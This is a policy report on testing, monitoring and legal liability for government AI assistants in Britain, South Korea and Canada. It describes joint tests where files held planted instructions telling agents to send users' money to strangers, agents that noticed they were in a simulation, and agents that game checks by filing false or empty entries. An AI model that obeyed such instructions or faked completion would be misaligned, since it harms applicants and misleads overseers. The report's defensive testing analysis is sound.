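Several middle powers have already practised testing agents together through a network of government AI institutes, founded in November 2024, that includes Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and in July 2025 it published initial results from a third, which was the first devoted to agents.

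*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no mistake could affect a real account.

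| Kind of task | Example | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Find someone else's chat history | Refuse |
| Ordinary request with a planted instruction | A file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignore or refuse the instruction |
| Ordinary request with a hidden risk | Send information to a person whose name several contacts share | Ask which one, or complete the task safely |

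The better model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33 to 57 per cent across the languages. The other averaged 23 per cent. English had a small advantage overall, but only with the better model, and no language was consistently safer than the others. A government therefore can't assume that its agent's test results in English will hold in Korean or Welsh.

These rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent failed if it refused an ordinary request or could not operate its tools in a task with a hidden risk. About 30 per cent of the ordinary tasks in English ended in execution failures, some caused by faulty tools or translations. Each task ran only once per language and model, so the exercise did not measure consistency. South Korea's institute separately varied the setting that controls how random a model's output is and found no significant effect on the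 better model's safety, which suggests that reducing randomness is not an easy way to make an agent safer.

Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked it. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, the two judges disagreed with the people in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average. In most languages the judges were too lenient. One recognised that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Newer models may judge better, but for many government tasks testers can avoid the problem by comparing the database with the correct result, such as the right start date for a claim.

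Some problems came from the test systems themselves. One simulated search tool did not accept the search terms that the real website uses, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation. An agent that detects a test may behave differently in real use. In a separate part on cybersecurity, the two models tested ran into technical faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Without reading the records of those runs, testers could have blamed the models for all of these failures.

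In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, but leaves tests of agents to other guides.

### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Suppose a test counts a rent application as successful when the agency issues a receipt. If the form requires a lease that the applicant doesn't have, an agent could tick "no written lease", or attach a blank page, and still get the receipt. Developers train agents partly by rewarding runs that pass an automatic check, which also rewards any shortcut that passes the check.

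UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting cheating rates as minimums because this monitor can miss cases. The American standards institute NIST describes a related problem, in which an agent solves a test with information it would not have in real use. In a test copy of a government system, that information could be a correctly completed form left over from an earlier run, which is another reason to reset the copy between runs.

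If a supplier switches to a cheaper model, its agent could cheat far more often while citizens see no difference. Suppose the old model takes a shortcut that leaves a false or empty entry in 1 per cent of applications, and the new one does so in 20 per cent. Among 10,000 applications a month, the number with such an entry would rise from 100 to 2,000, and every applicant could still get a receipt. A ministry should therefore measure cheating before launch and after every change of model.

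The team could test for cheating with tasks that have no honest solution. In 50 test cases, say, the applicant has no lease and no way to get one, and the rules allow no exception. The agent should stop and explain why. Any receipt in these 50 cases means the agent has cheated or made a serious mistake, and the team can count receipts without interpreting the agent's reasoning. The expected results should be stored where the agent can't read them.

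### Britain's employment assistant

The British government planned its GOV.UK assistant as a series of tests. In March 2025, before the tender, DSIT told possible suppliers that any national contract would depend on the idea proving valuable, feasible and deliverable at several stage-gates, points where a project has to pass a review before it can continue. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (August 2025) describes three stages:

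| Stage | Work | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | User research, early prototypes and a survey of the available data | Complete by August 2025 |
| Pilot | Officials and an AI company build and test a prototype | Six to twelve months |
| Scale | National release, if every earlier stage succeeds | From late 2027 |

The government promised that using the assistant would be optional and that the state would own it. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the project would go ahead only if the technology was safe and reliable.

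DSIT's tender notice based the award on a technical evaluation of the bids, and the department chose Anthropic. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced the partnership on 27 January 2026, with a pilot expected later that year.

The first version does less than the government originally proposed. In August 2025 the government described agents that would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. If the employment pilot succeeded, later versions might help people who had moved house by changing the address on their digital driving licence, registering them with a doctor and registering them to vote. The assistant that Anthropic described in January gives jobseekers career advice, helps them find training, explains the available support and directs them to the right service. It remembers earlier conversations, but users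 control what it remembers and can opt out at any time.

It is easy to test whether the assistant directs invented jobseekers to the right services, because officials can agree on the right service for each one. They can also test whether it forgets information when asked. A simulated user could mention in one session that she left her last job because of depression, ask the assistant to forget this, and return a month later. The test would check the new advice and the stored data for any trace of the illness.

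Career advice has no single correct outcome, so the pilot needs a different test for it. The department could offer the assistant to a random half of the jobseekers who volunteer and compare how many in each half are in work or training six months later. To reliably detect a rise from 50 to 53 per cent, it would need about 4,400 people in each half. A smaller pilot could still find technical faults, but it probably couldn't show whether the assistant helps people find jobs.

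As of early December 2026, neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have published the pilot's findings or the scores that the assistant must reach at each stage-gate. The work may be running late, since the government announced the partnership almost four months after the contract was due to start. On 20 November the government announced another project, in which its own engineers will build AI tools to guide young people in the Liverpool area into jobs, apprenticeships and training (Cabinet Office, *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work*, 2026). That suggests continued interest in the idea but does not show that the first assistant works.

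The staged design is good, but it protects the public only if the team sets the required scores before it sees the results. Otherwise, a department that has already announced a national release for late 2027 will be tempted to call almost any result good enough.

### South Korea's closed beta

유 reported that AI for All's closed betas began on 16 October 2026 to check the services' quality and how well they complete tasks in real use. The ministry and the companies do not appear to have published how many people took part, which tasks they tried, how many they completed correctly or what the government's private check found. Companies have some reason to keep early failures private, since a closed beta is supposed to find them. But the state is supplying the chips for a national service, and a short table of results would reveal no trade secrets.

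The betas may also have provided little evidence about agents, because most of the agent functions will not arrive until 2027. Those functions will need their own trial. According to 이, NIPA also wants to admit other companies' agents to the platform once privacy and security measures are in place. Each of those agents will need testing too.

The ministry could build one test copy for all three services and give every agent the same invented citizens. South Korea's AI safety institute already has staff with relevant experience from the joint exercise. For each task, the ministry could publish the number of attempts, the share that ended in the correct final state and the share that the agent handed to an official. Citizens could then compare the three services by these results as well as by their number of users.

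### Reducing human review in stages

Even a good test copy lacks some of the oddities of real applications, so officials should check an agent's first real cases before they take effect. They can't do this forever, because if each check takes 15 minutes, 1,000 applications a week would take 250 hours.

The American state of Utah has approved a pilot that is a useful model, in which an AI from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI handles only medicines that a patient has already been prescribed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Complex cases go to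 clinicians automatically. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will later check 10 per cent of cases and then a random sample, and that the state's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension in April. A government that plans to reduce review should involve the relevant professional bodies before it starts.

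If reviewers find no serious errors in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. For the Utah pilot, counting one decision per patient, that upper limit is 1.2 per cent after the first 250 patients and 0.24 per cent after all 1,250. If an agent only orders certificates, a possible error rate of 1.2 per cent may be low enough to stop approving each case in advance, but it would be too high for an agent that files disability claims. The number of cases in each stage should therefore depend on how much harm an error can do.

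Another weakness of the fixed numbers is that the first 250 people to use a new service are probably comfortable with technology and may have simple circumstances. An agent could reach the second stage without having handled a case involving foreign income or a child who lives with each parent in turn. A benefits agency could count each type of case separately, and move a type to the next stage only when its error rate is below a preset limit. After a change of model, every type should return to approval in advance for at least a short period.

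Checking a small random sample of decisions each week takes little work but can be slow to reveal a problem. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong and officials check 20 a week, they have an 18 per cent chance of seeing an error in a given week. The chance rises to about 91 per cent over 12 weeks, but an agent that handles 1,000 applications a week will have made about 120 mistakes by then. Officials can shorten the delay by also checking every case with a warning sign, such as a changed bank account.

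All of this assumes that reviewers catch the errors, which is hard when 99 of every 100 cases are correct. The agency can measure the share they catch by planting errors among the cases and removing them before they take effect. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 60 per cent. Finding no errors in 1,250 real cases is then compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.4 per cent, instead of the 0.24 per cent that would apply if reviewers caught every error.

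## Who answers when the assistant is wrong

At a parliamentary audit in October 2026, Kim Jang-gyeom, a South Korean National Assembly member from the opposition People Power Party, asked science minister Bae Kyung-hoon who would pay if AI for All misinformed an older person about the basic pension, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나*. Kim argued that responsibility was unclear because several companies run each service together and use several models.

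In an invented case, Mrs Yoon, who is 67, asks one of the services in February 2027 whether she qualifies for South Korea's basic pension. It counts the full value of her flat, ignoring the deduction the rules allow, and tells her she has too much property. A neighbour corrects the mistake in November, and she applies that month. The pension starts from the month of application, so she loses nine months of payments, from February to October. If her pension is 350,000 won a month, she loses 3.15 million won.

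### Four possible defendants

Mrs Yoon could try to recover the money from the company that runs the service, the developer of its model, the science ministry or the pension agency.

| Defendant | What she would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (SK Telecom, Kakao or KT) | A false answer, a lack of reasonable care and a resulting loss | The company holds nearly all the evidence |
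| Model developer | A fault in the model, and harm that the developer could have foreseen | She can't tell a model error from a search error |
| Science ministry | An unlawful act by officials, or by a company performing a public duty for the state | Funding a service is different from giving the advice |
| Pension agency | Wrong guidance or data from the agency | The agency's own page may have been correct |

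The operator is the most promising defendant. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove what the chatbot told her, that the operator had been careless, and that she would otherwise have applied and succeeded. Pension records can show that she qualified, but she has no way of knowing whether the operator tested its chatbot on questions about property. In a contract claim, the operator would have to show that it was not at fault. But she would first have to prove that it had promised her correct answers, and a free chatbot's terms are unlikely to include that promise. A court could also reduce her damages if it thought she should have checked.

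A claim against the model's developer is harder. If Kakao's service used LG's EXAONE, the error could have come from the model, the search software or Kakao's instructions. Korean law can make several wrongdoers jointly liable when nobody can tell whose act caused the damage, but she would still need evidence that LG had done something wrong. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발* (정, 2026) reports that lawyers in the United States expect negligence cases against AI developers to depend largely on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Every developer knows that models make false statements, but LG could still argue that it did not expect an operator to let the model answer pension questions unchecked. South Korea's product liability law probably wouldn't help her either, because it covers movable goods.

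The state is liable under the State Compensation Act if an official intentionally or negligently causes unlawful damage while performing official duties. The same applies to a private person the state has entrusted with a public duty. A company that answers general questions under its own name hardly fits that description. A company whose agent orders certificates from a state register comes closer, so the state's liability may grow as these services move from answering questions to carrying out transactions. Mrs Yoon might also have a claim if officials had seen test results showing the error and let the service open anyway.

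Most people in her position would not sue. Suppose the same error costs 10,000 people 3.15 million won each, or 31.5 billion won in total. If 2 per cent of them sue and half of those win, the operator pays 315 million won, which is 1 per cent of the harm. At that rate, the operator has little financial reason to spend more on testing.

### From the audit to the terms of use

Before the audit, the National Assembly Research Service, which advises members of parliament, had reported that people harmed by AI for All would have difficulty obtaining compensation, according to 서. Kim cited this analysis at the audit to argue that the state could hardly compensate users directly. He added that people might expect the state to pay anyway, because the government leads the programme and chose its name.

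Bae replied that an identifiable operator provides each service, however many models it uses, and promised to clarify how the participating companies would share responsibility. This is a good answer about whom to approach first, since someone who uses Toktok Baksa deals with Kakao and need not know which model wrote the reply. The answer is weaker for Kakao's planned marketplace of other firms' agents and for KT's assistant inside shopping sites, where users may not know whose service they are using. It also does not reduce what Mrs Yoon has to prove.

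The ministry went further in a written answer that Kim's office released on 6 November. It planned to discuss terms of use under which the companies would receive reports of harm, investigate them and handle compensation. It said it would also consider letting users see or obtain the records they need as evidence, and that it wanted to reduce their burden of proof.

Kim replied that access to records should be a legal right, not just a recommendation, and offered to amend the law if necessary. He has a good case, because a company can usually change its terms, and a law could also set how long the company must keep the records. But terms of use can take effect on the first day, while a law may take years, so the ministry has good reason to start with the terms.

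The terms would help more if they said what happens when the company and the user disagree. They could give the company 30 days to investigate, require it to produce the conversation, and let the user take the case to an independent mediator at the company's expense. If the company couldn't produce a conversation it had promised to keep, the mediator could accept the user's credible account. Dishonest users might exploit that rule, but only where the company had lost its records.

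### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a service uses it and label its output, and they can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to give the advance notice. The notice would not have helped Mrs Yoon, who knew that she was talking to an AI, and she would not have received any of the fine.

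The Act places stricter duties on high-impact AI, meaning systems in listed fields that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service. Mrs Yoon's chatbot probably falls outside this category, since it only gave her an opinion and a local authority decides on pensions. An agent that checks eligibility and files the application is harder to classify, especially if officials rely on its check. A company in doubt can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification. But the ministry also sponsors this programme, and a high-impact classification could delay its own launch.

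The operator of a high-impact service must manage the risks, have ways to explain results and protect users, arrange human supervision, and keep documents that prove all this. According to the lawyer Lee Keun-woo in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (2026), an operator that adds instructions and document search to another firm's model will probably not count as a developer. The law then treats some of the operator's duties as fulfilled if the developer has fulfilled them, but the operator is still responsible for supervision and record-keeping. It must also be able to show what the developer did, although the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. Lee advises operators to secure the documents by contract, which is another reason to negotiate access before signing.

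The Act also lets people affected by AI request an explanation of the logic behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. That could help Mrs Yoon discover that the chatbot had ignored the deduction. But none of the article headings in the official list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) concerns compensation, so she would have to use the explanation in an ordinary claim. APC (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, lists inadequate rights and remedies for affected people among the main controversies over the Act. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act's limits in social security, finds that the Act both protects rights and supports industry but leans towards industry.

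Enforcement has been light so far. The government promised a grace period of at least a year. In October, all eight employees responsible for high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency also had other duties, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토*. The agency's head said he would consider hiring more people.

Members of parliament have proposed additions. A bill from June would require companies to set an agent's permissions in advance (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Another, from September, would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI judgements in public services (김, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*). A right to a review could help Mrs Yoon, because it would cost her much less than a lawsuit, but only if the law treated a chatbot's informal answer as a judgement.

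### The proposed user-protection law

On 30 November, Kwon Eun-jeong, a law professor at Gachon University, presented the outline of a separate law to protect users of AI services. Kwon leads the group that is drafting it for the country's media and communications regulator. As 서's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) reports, the outline would require an agent's provider to:

- keep the agent within the authority the user gave it;
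- get the user's confirmation before important acts;
- record what the agent does;
- let the user stop it immediately.

Under the proposal, the law would presume that a provider was negligent if its agent caused harm by acting without confirmation. Suppose an agent withdraws a man's housing application without asking him, and he loses his place in the queue. Today he would have to prove that the provider was negligent. With the presumption, he would have to show the unconfirmed withdrawal and his loss, and the provider would have to prove that it had taken proper care. This is workable because the record of the agent's actions shows whether he confirmed the withdrawal.

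The presumption would not help Mrs Yoon, because the chatbot explained a rule and took no action that needed her confirmation. Under the published outline, she would still have to prove negligence. Yet wrong explanations are the more likely problem in the first months of AI for All, since most agent functions will not arrive until 2027.

A rule based on confirmation also gives companies a reason to collect as many clicks as possible. Park Tae-woong, who chairs the public-sector group of the National AI Strategy Committee, warned on 12 November against letting a provider escape responsibility because it had disclosed that the service was AI or the user had pressed "confirm". 안 reports that Park wants agent providers and payment companies to bear the initial liability for transactions that exceed a user's explicit instructions. The law could count a confirmation only if the screen showed the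 exact act and its main consequence.

Kim Ha-na, a lawyer at the November event, proposed a broader solution after discussing the death of a teenager who had been using a chatbot. She would require companies to keep conversations and let users obtain them, and she would put the burden of proof on the companies. She also called for class actions, which would suit errors that cost many people a little money each. Under such a rule, Mrs Yoon would have to show what the assistant answered and what she lost, and the operator would have to show that it had tested and maintained its pension answers properly. Operators might respond by refusing more questions about benefits.

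Industry representatives accepted the need for protection but raised several objections. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the AI company Wrtn, said a law could not realistically prescribe every element of a service's design. He suggested starting with voluntary rules and legislating where they fell short. This is a reasonable way to settle technical details, which the outline already leaves to industry codes subject to government approval. But the voluntary guideline that Wrtn is helping to prepare covers character chatbots and addresses issues such as age checks and excessive dependence, so it would not help someone recover a lost pension.

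Ko also wants regulators to consolidate rules instead of adding more. The government shares this concern. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said in November that ministries should align their laws with the AI Basic Act (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*). Kwon's outline would adjust duties that a company already meets under another law. Overlap is a risk for notices, records and safety measures, but much less so for compensation, which the Basic Act leaves out.

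Han Seung-hye, of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, objected that service providers could become responsible for technical features they cannot change. KT, for example, cannot repair a model from Upstage, but it can test the model, limit the questions it answers or choose another one, while Mrs Yoon can do none of these things. The fairest arrangement is probably for the operator to compensate the user first and then recover a share from the developer under their contract. Small operators might struggle to recover money from a large developer, but the three operators in AI for All are big enough to negotiate.

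At the event, the prosecutor Shin Hye-jin expected ministries to spend years negotiating over a new law. Japan's economy ministry tried a quicker method in April 2026, when it published *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), a guide to how existing civil liability law applies to AI. In an August 2025 briefing for its study group, the ministry explained that uncertainty about the law could discourage people from using AI, and that technical disputes could make trials very long. The group discussed hypothetical cases, including one with several responsible parties. South Korea's government could publish a similar guide covering AI for All within months, with the pension question as its first case. The guide would not bind the courts, but it could help companies and users settle many disputes out of court.

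### What a tribunal decided about an airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice comes from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's correct policy, which did not allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

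In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

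Two features of the case would help Mrs Yoon. The tribunal held the airline liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page, so an operator can't assume that adding a source shifts the risk to the user. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, so he didn't have to argue about what the chatbot had told him.

The ruling's authority is limited, however. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and Canadian law doesn't apply in South Korea. Air Canada was also free to give Moffatt the discount because it sets its own fares, a freedom that a public agency often doesn't have.

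### When the state gives wrong advice

In many legal systems, wrong official advice does not entitle anyone to a benefit that the law does not grant. The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former navy welder with a disability pension, had asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The court held that he could not recover them, because the government may spend public money only as Congress has authorised.

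The rule protects the budget and treats people equally, since two people in the same circumstances should not receive different pensions because one spoke to a careless official. It also makes the person least able to prevent the error bear the whole loss. South Korean courts sometimes protect people who relied on an official statement, but only if it expressed an agency's official position. A statement from a chatbot run by a telecoms company would probably not qualify.

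The rule is easier to defend in some cases than in others. In an earlier example, GOV.UK Chat wrongly told someone that giving a house to their sister would incur no capital gains tax. The tax was due whatever the chatbot had told them, so forgiving it would give them an advantage over other taxpayers. A fair remedy would waive any penalty and allow more time to pay. Mrs Yoon, by contrast, met every condition for the pension except applying on time. Paying her would give her only what parliament had intended her to have, using money the state saved because of the error.

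Some countries already have a remedy for people who lose benefits because of poor official advice. Under Canada's Old Age Security Act, if someone loses a benefit because of wrong advice or an administrative error, the minister must put them in the position they would otherwise have been in, but has discretion over how. German courts have developed a similar claim in social security law. When an agency has failed in its duty to advise someone, it may have to treat a late application as if it had arrived on time.

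South Korea could adapt this idea by treating the date of a saved conversation as the date of the application. Mrs Yoon would show the February conversation, and the pension agency would confirm that she had qualified since then and pay her the 3.15 million won. She would not have to prove negligence. Apart from administrative costs, the state would pay no more than if the advice had been correct. People could falsely claim that a chatbot had misled them, but the agency could detect most false claims by checking a reliably dated conversation.

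This remedy would need legislation, because a private operator's chatbot isn't part of the agency. It would also weaken the operator's incentive to improve its answers, since the state would be paying. The ministry could restore that incentive by deducting the cost of handling each confirmed error, and perhaps a fixed penalty, from the operating subsidy it plans to pay from 2027.

### Impact assessments and public registers

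Canada also requires federal departments to examine automated decisions in advance. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questionnaire produces a score for the system's likely impact, and the score determines one of four levels:

| Share of the maximum score | Level | Examples of what follows |
|---|---|---|
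| Up to 25% | I | Basic notice and explanation |
| 26–50% | II | Outside review, but a system may still decide alone |
| 51–75% | III | A person makes the final decision |
| Over 75% | IV | The strictest review and approval |

A department that scores at least 80 per cent on its safeguards can reduce its impact score by 15 per cent. A benefits system with an impact score of 55 per cent would then fall from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding good safeguards is sensible, but the department answers the questions itself, so an optimistic official can remove the human check by overrating the other safeguards.

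The directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A chatbot that only explains pensions may therefore fall outside it, although its mistakes can stop people from asking for a decision.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that interact directly with the public. Departments publish a record of who owns the tool, how it works, who supplied it and how people can appeal. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat includes the model version and data flows. Similar records for the three services in AI for All could resolve, before anyone is harmed, Kim's question about who is responsible.

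Neither tool provides compensation, but both can help a claimant. If a department's published assessment lists wrong pension advice as a risk, the department can hardly argue later that nobody could have foreseen the error. Lawyers who realise this may advise officials to write as little as possible. A government could discourage this by treating a missing or vague assessment as evidence of carelessness.

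### Whether a warning is enough

Public chatbots usually warn users that the chatbot can make mistakes. But South Korea's government wants people to use AI as routinely as reading and arithmetic, which makes it harder to blame users for relying on it. Under Korean law, a company's standard terms cannot exclude its liability for deliberate harm or gross negligence, though they may be able to limit its liability for ordinary carelessness if there is a good reason.

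The British case *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) offers a practical test of when such a limit is fair. A surveyor had overlooked a badly supported chimney, which later fell through the roof of a modest house. The paperwork disclaimed responsibility, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found the disclaimer unreasonable. Lord Griffiths, one of the judges, asked whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear the loss.

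Mrs Yoon has no bargaining power, because she can only accept the terms or not use the service. She could phone the pension agency for advice instead, which favours the disclaimer as long as the government keeps enough staff to answer. The rules on property are complicated, but they are published, so an operator can test its answers against them. The loss is large for her but trivial for a telecoms company. The company could ordinarily insure against such claims, but *AI Risks Are Growing* (Financial News, 2026) reports that insurers including W. R. Berkley have asked regulators to let them exclude damage caused by AI. Unlike the house buyer, she paid nothing for the advice, and a court might expect less from a free service.

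On this test, a general warning is fair for a recipe or a history question but not for a confident statement that someone doesn't qualify for a pension. To be useful, a warning must also show people when an answer is worth checking. If 2 per cent of those pension statements are wrong and each error costs 3.15 million won, the average loss is 63,000 won per answer, which easily justifies a phone call. Few people would make the same effort to check a library's opening hours. If the same warning appears under both answers, users will soon learn to ignore it.

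The operator could instead offer an official decision with every answer that tells someone they don't qualify for a benefit. The chatbot would give its reason, such as the value it had counted for the flat, and a button would send the question to the pension agency. If the law counted pressing the button as an application, Mrs Yoon would be covered from February even if the agency took months to reply. The agency would also receive many hopeless applications and would need enough staff to handle them.

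## Watching the service after launch, and when to withdraw it

An operator can correct an error or compensate people for it only if somebody notices it. In the pension example, a neighbour noticed the error in Mrs Yoon's case after nine months, and by then the assistant had probably told many other people the same thing about their flats. Officials who read a few dozen of its pension answers each week could have found the mistake much sooner.

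### What changes after release

Pre-launch test results become less reliable every month, even if the software doesn't change. The most predictable reason is that the rules change. When Canada presented its federal budget on 4 November 2025, a trial assistant called AI Answers was taking questions from visitors to the government's website. Its builders, the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), added instructions about the budget within an hour and report that every public question about the announcement got a clear and accurate answer. They knew the budget date in advance, but a court ruling or a correction to an official web page can come without warning, so each agency needs a named person who tells the chatbot team about such changes the same day.

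The model can also change, sometimes without an announcement. Simpson and his co-authors saw most of a model's errors disappear within a month, although the model's name stayed the same. New errors could appear in the same way.

People's questions also change with the season and the news. Between February and April 2025, before the tax deadline, Canadians asked Charlie, their tax agency's chatbot, more than 430,000 questions about the agency's electronic services, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). Attackers learn from one another, and a trick that failed in December may work in February after someone has improved it. The team should add each new trick to its tests.

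### A monitoring routine

| When | What the team does | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Every working day | Officials score 40 randomly chosen answers | A general decline |
| At every change, and weekly without one | Software reruns a fixed set of questions | Old answers that a new model, filter or page has broken |
| Every week | Staff trace each complaint to its conversation and sort complaints by topic | Errors that users noticed |
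| Within a day of a serious error | The operator writes an incident report | The cause, and how many other people got the same answer |
| Every quarter | Analysts compare languages, ways of access and groups of users | Problems that the average hides |

Checking 40 answers a day at five minutes each takes more than three hours. Real questions have no reference answers, so the officials have to look up the rules, and hard cases will take longer. When a rule changes, they must also update the fixed questions before the next test, or it will mark correct answers as wrong. The team should compare results on individual questions as well as the total, because a new model can match the old one's score of 950 out of 1,000 while correcting 30 old errors and introducing 30 new ones.

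The people who score the answers need checking as well. Canada's tax agency reviewed more than 132,000 of its staff's phone calls in 2024–25. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) re-examined a sample of these reviews. The agency had rated all the business tax calls in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors found only half of them complete. One evaluator had passed a call after checking only one answer, although the others were wrong. Double marking should therefore continue after launch, with officials from outside the team rescoring a tenth of the sampled answers.

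The auditors also found that when a review revealed an error, nobody corrected what the caller had been told. A chatbot's errors are easier to correct, because its operator can search the logs for everyone who received the same wrong answer, notify logged-in users and post a correction for the rest. AI Answers shows an identification code under each conversation, so a person who complains can point staff to the exact exchange.

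Small groups still need separate samples after the launch. In its second trial, AI Answers took questions in 22 languages other than English and French, and the evaluation covered 94 of the answers, or about four per language. That sample is large enough to notice a general translation problem but too small to judge any one language. Some gaps can be found without statistics. TIGTA (2026), the watchdog for the American tax authority, asked for the Spanish version of a tax chatbot to accept typed questions, as the English one did. The team could also recruit older volunteers and volunteers with disabilities to try the same tasks every quarter, instead of collecting personal data about every user.

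The operator should decide before the launch what each kind of finding will trigger:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An isolated error with little harm | Correct the page or the instructions the same day, then rerun the fixed questions |
| A serious error that recurs when the team repeats the question | Close that topic and send its questions to officials until the repair passes the tests |
| Leaked personal data, an action nobody approved, or too many errors overall | Shut down the service and direct people to the website and phone line |

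An official on duty should be able to take any of these steps, including at weekends, without waiting for a minister's approval.

### Canada's tax chatbot and the six questions

The Canada Revenue Agency announced its chatbot, Charlie, in February 2020. Charlie was rule-based, so unlike generative AI it did not write new text, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Nardi reports that it had cost more than C$18 million by December 2025, about three-quarters of it in salaries. People had asked it over 18 million questions, so the cost was about a dollar per question, whether or not Charlie answered correctly.

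In 2025, the Auditor General's staff asked Charlie six tax questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. They also put questions to other public AI tools and, between February and May, phoned the agency's own staff.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Charlie | 2 of 6 |
| Other public AI tools | 5 of 6 |
| Staff, individual taxes | 17% |
| Staff, benefits | 56% |
| Staff, business taxes | 54% |

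Newspapers reported Charlie's result as a 66 per cent error rate, but six questions are too few to establish such a figure. Charlie got two of the six right, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy of about 10 to 70 per cent. The agency had once measured its accuracy at 70 per cent, and a chatbot that accurate would still get two or fewer of six questions right in about 7 per cent of such tests. The gap between Charlie and the other tools could also be luck, since a gap at least this large would appear in about one test in four if they were equally accurate.

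The choice of questions mattered too. Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie struggled with business questions because it held only general information on personal income tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*). Taxpayers had no obvious way of knowing this, and a well-designed chatbot would have declined those questions. Six questions were enough to show that Charlie had a problem, and the agency could have followed up with a larger test of 600.

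The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the audit's findings. But in its notes for a committee appearance, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), it called the auditors' 167 phone calls a small sample and cited its own accuracy rate of 94 per cent. In February 2026, the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said the criticism rested on 50 calls out of 32 million, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026).

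The 32 million hardly matters, because the precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample. If 17 per cent of 50 calls went well, the true rate is probably between 9 and 30 per cent, far below 94 per cent. A better defence is that the two sides measured different things. The auditors phoned with general questions, which make up about a fifth of the calls that staff answer. In recordings of real calls about individual taxes, they found 93 per cent accuracy on questions about the caller's own account and 50 per cent on general ones.

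In November 2025 the agency replaced the old Charlie with a generative chatbot that draws on 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. Tests before the release suggested it was about 90 per cent accurate. The agency told parliament that it would have to review every transcript to determine exactly how many questions the new chatbot had answered correctly. But a random sample of 1,000 answers would give the rate to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough, and the agency already scores more than 100,000 staff calls a year.

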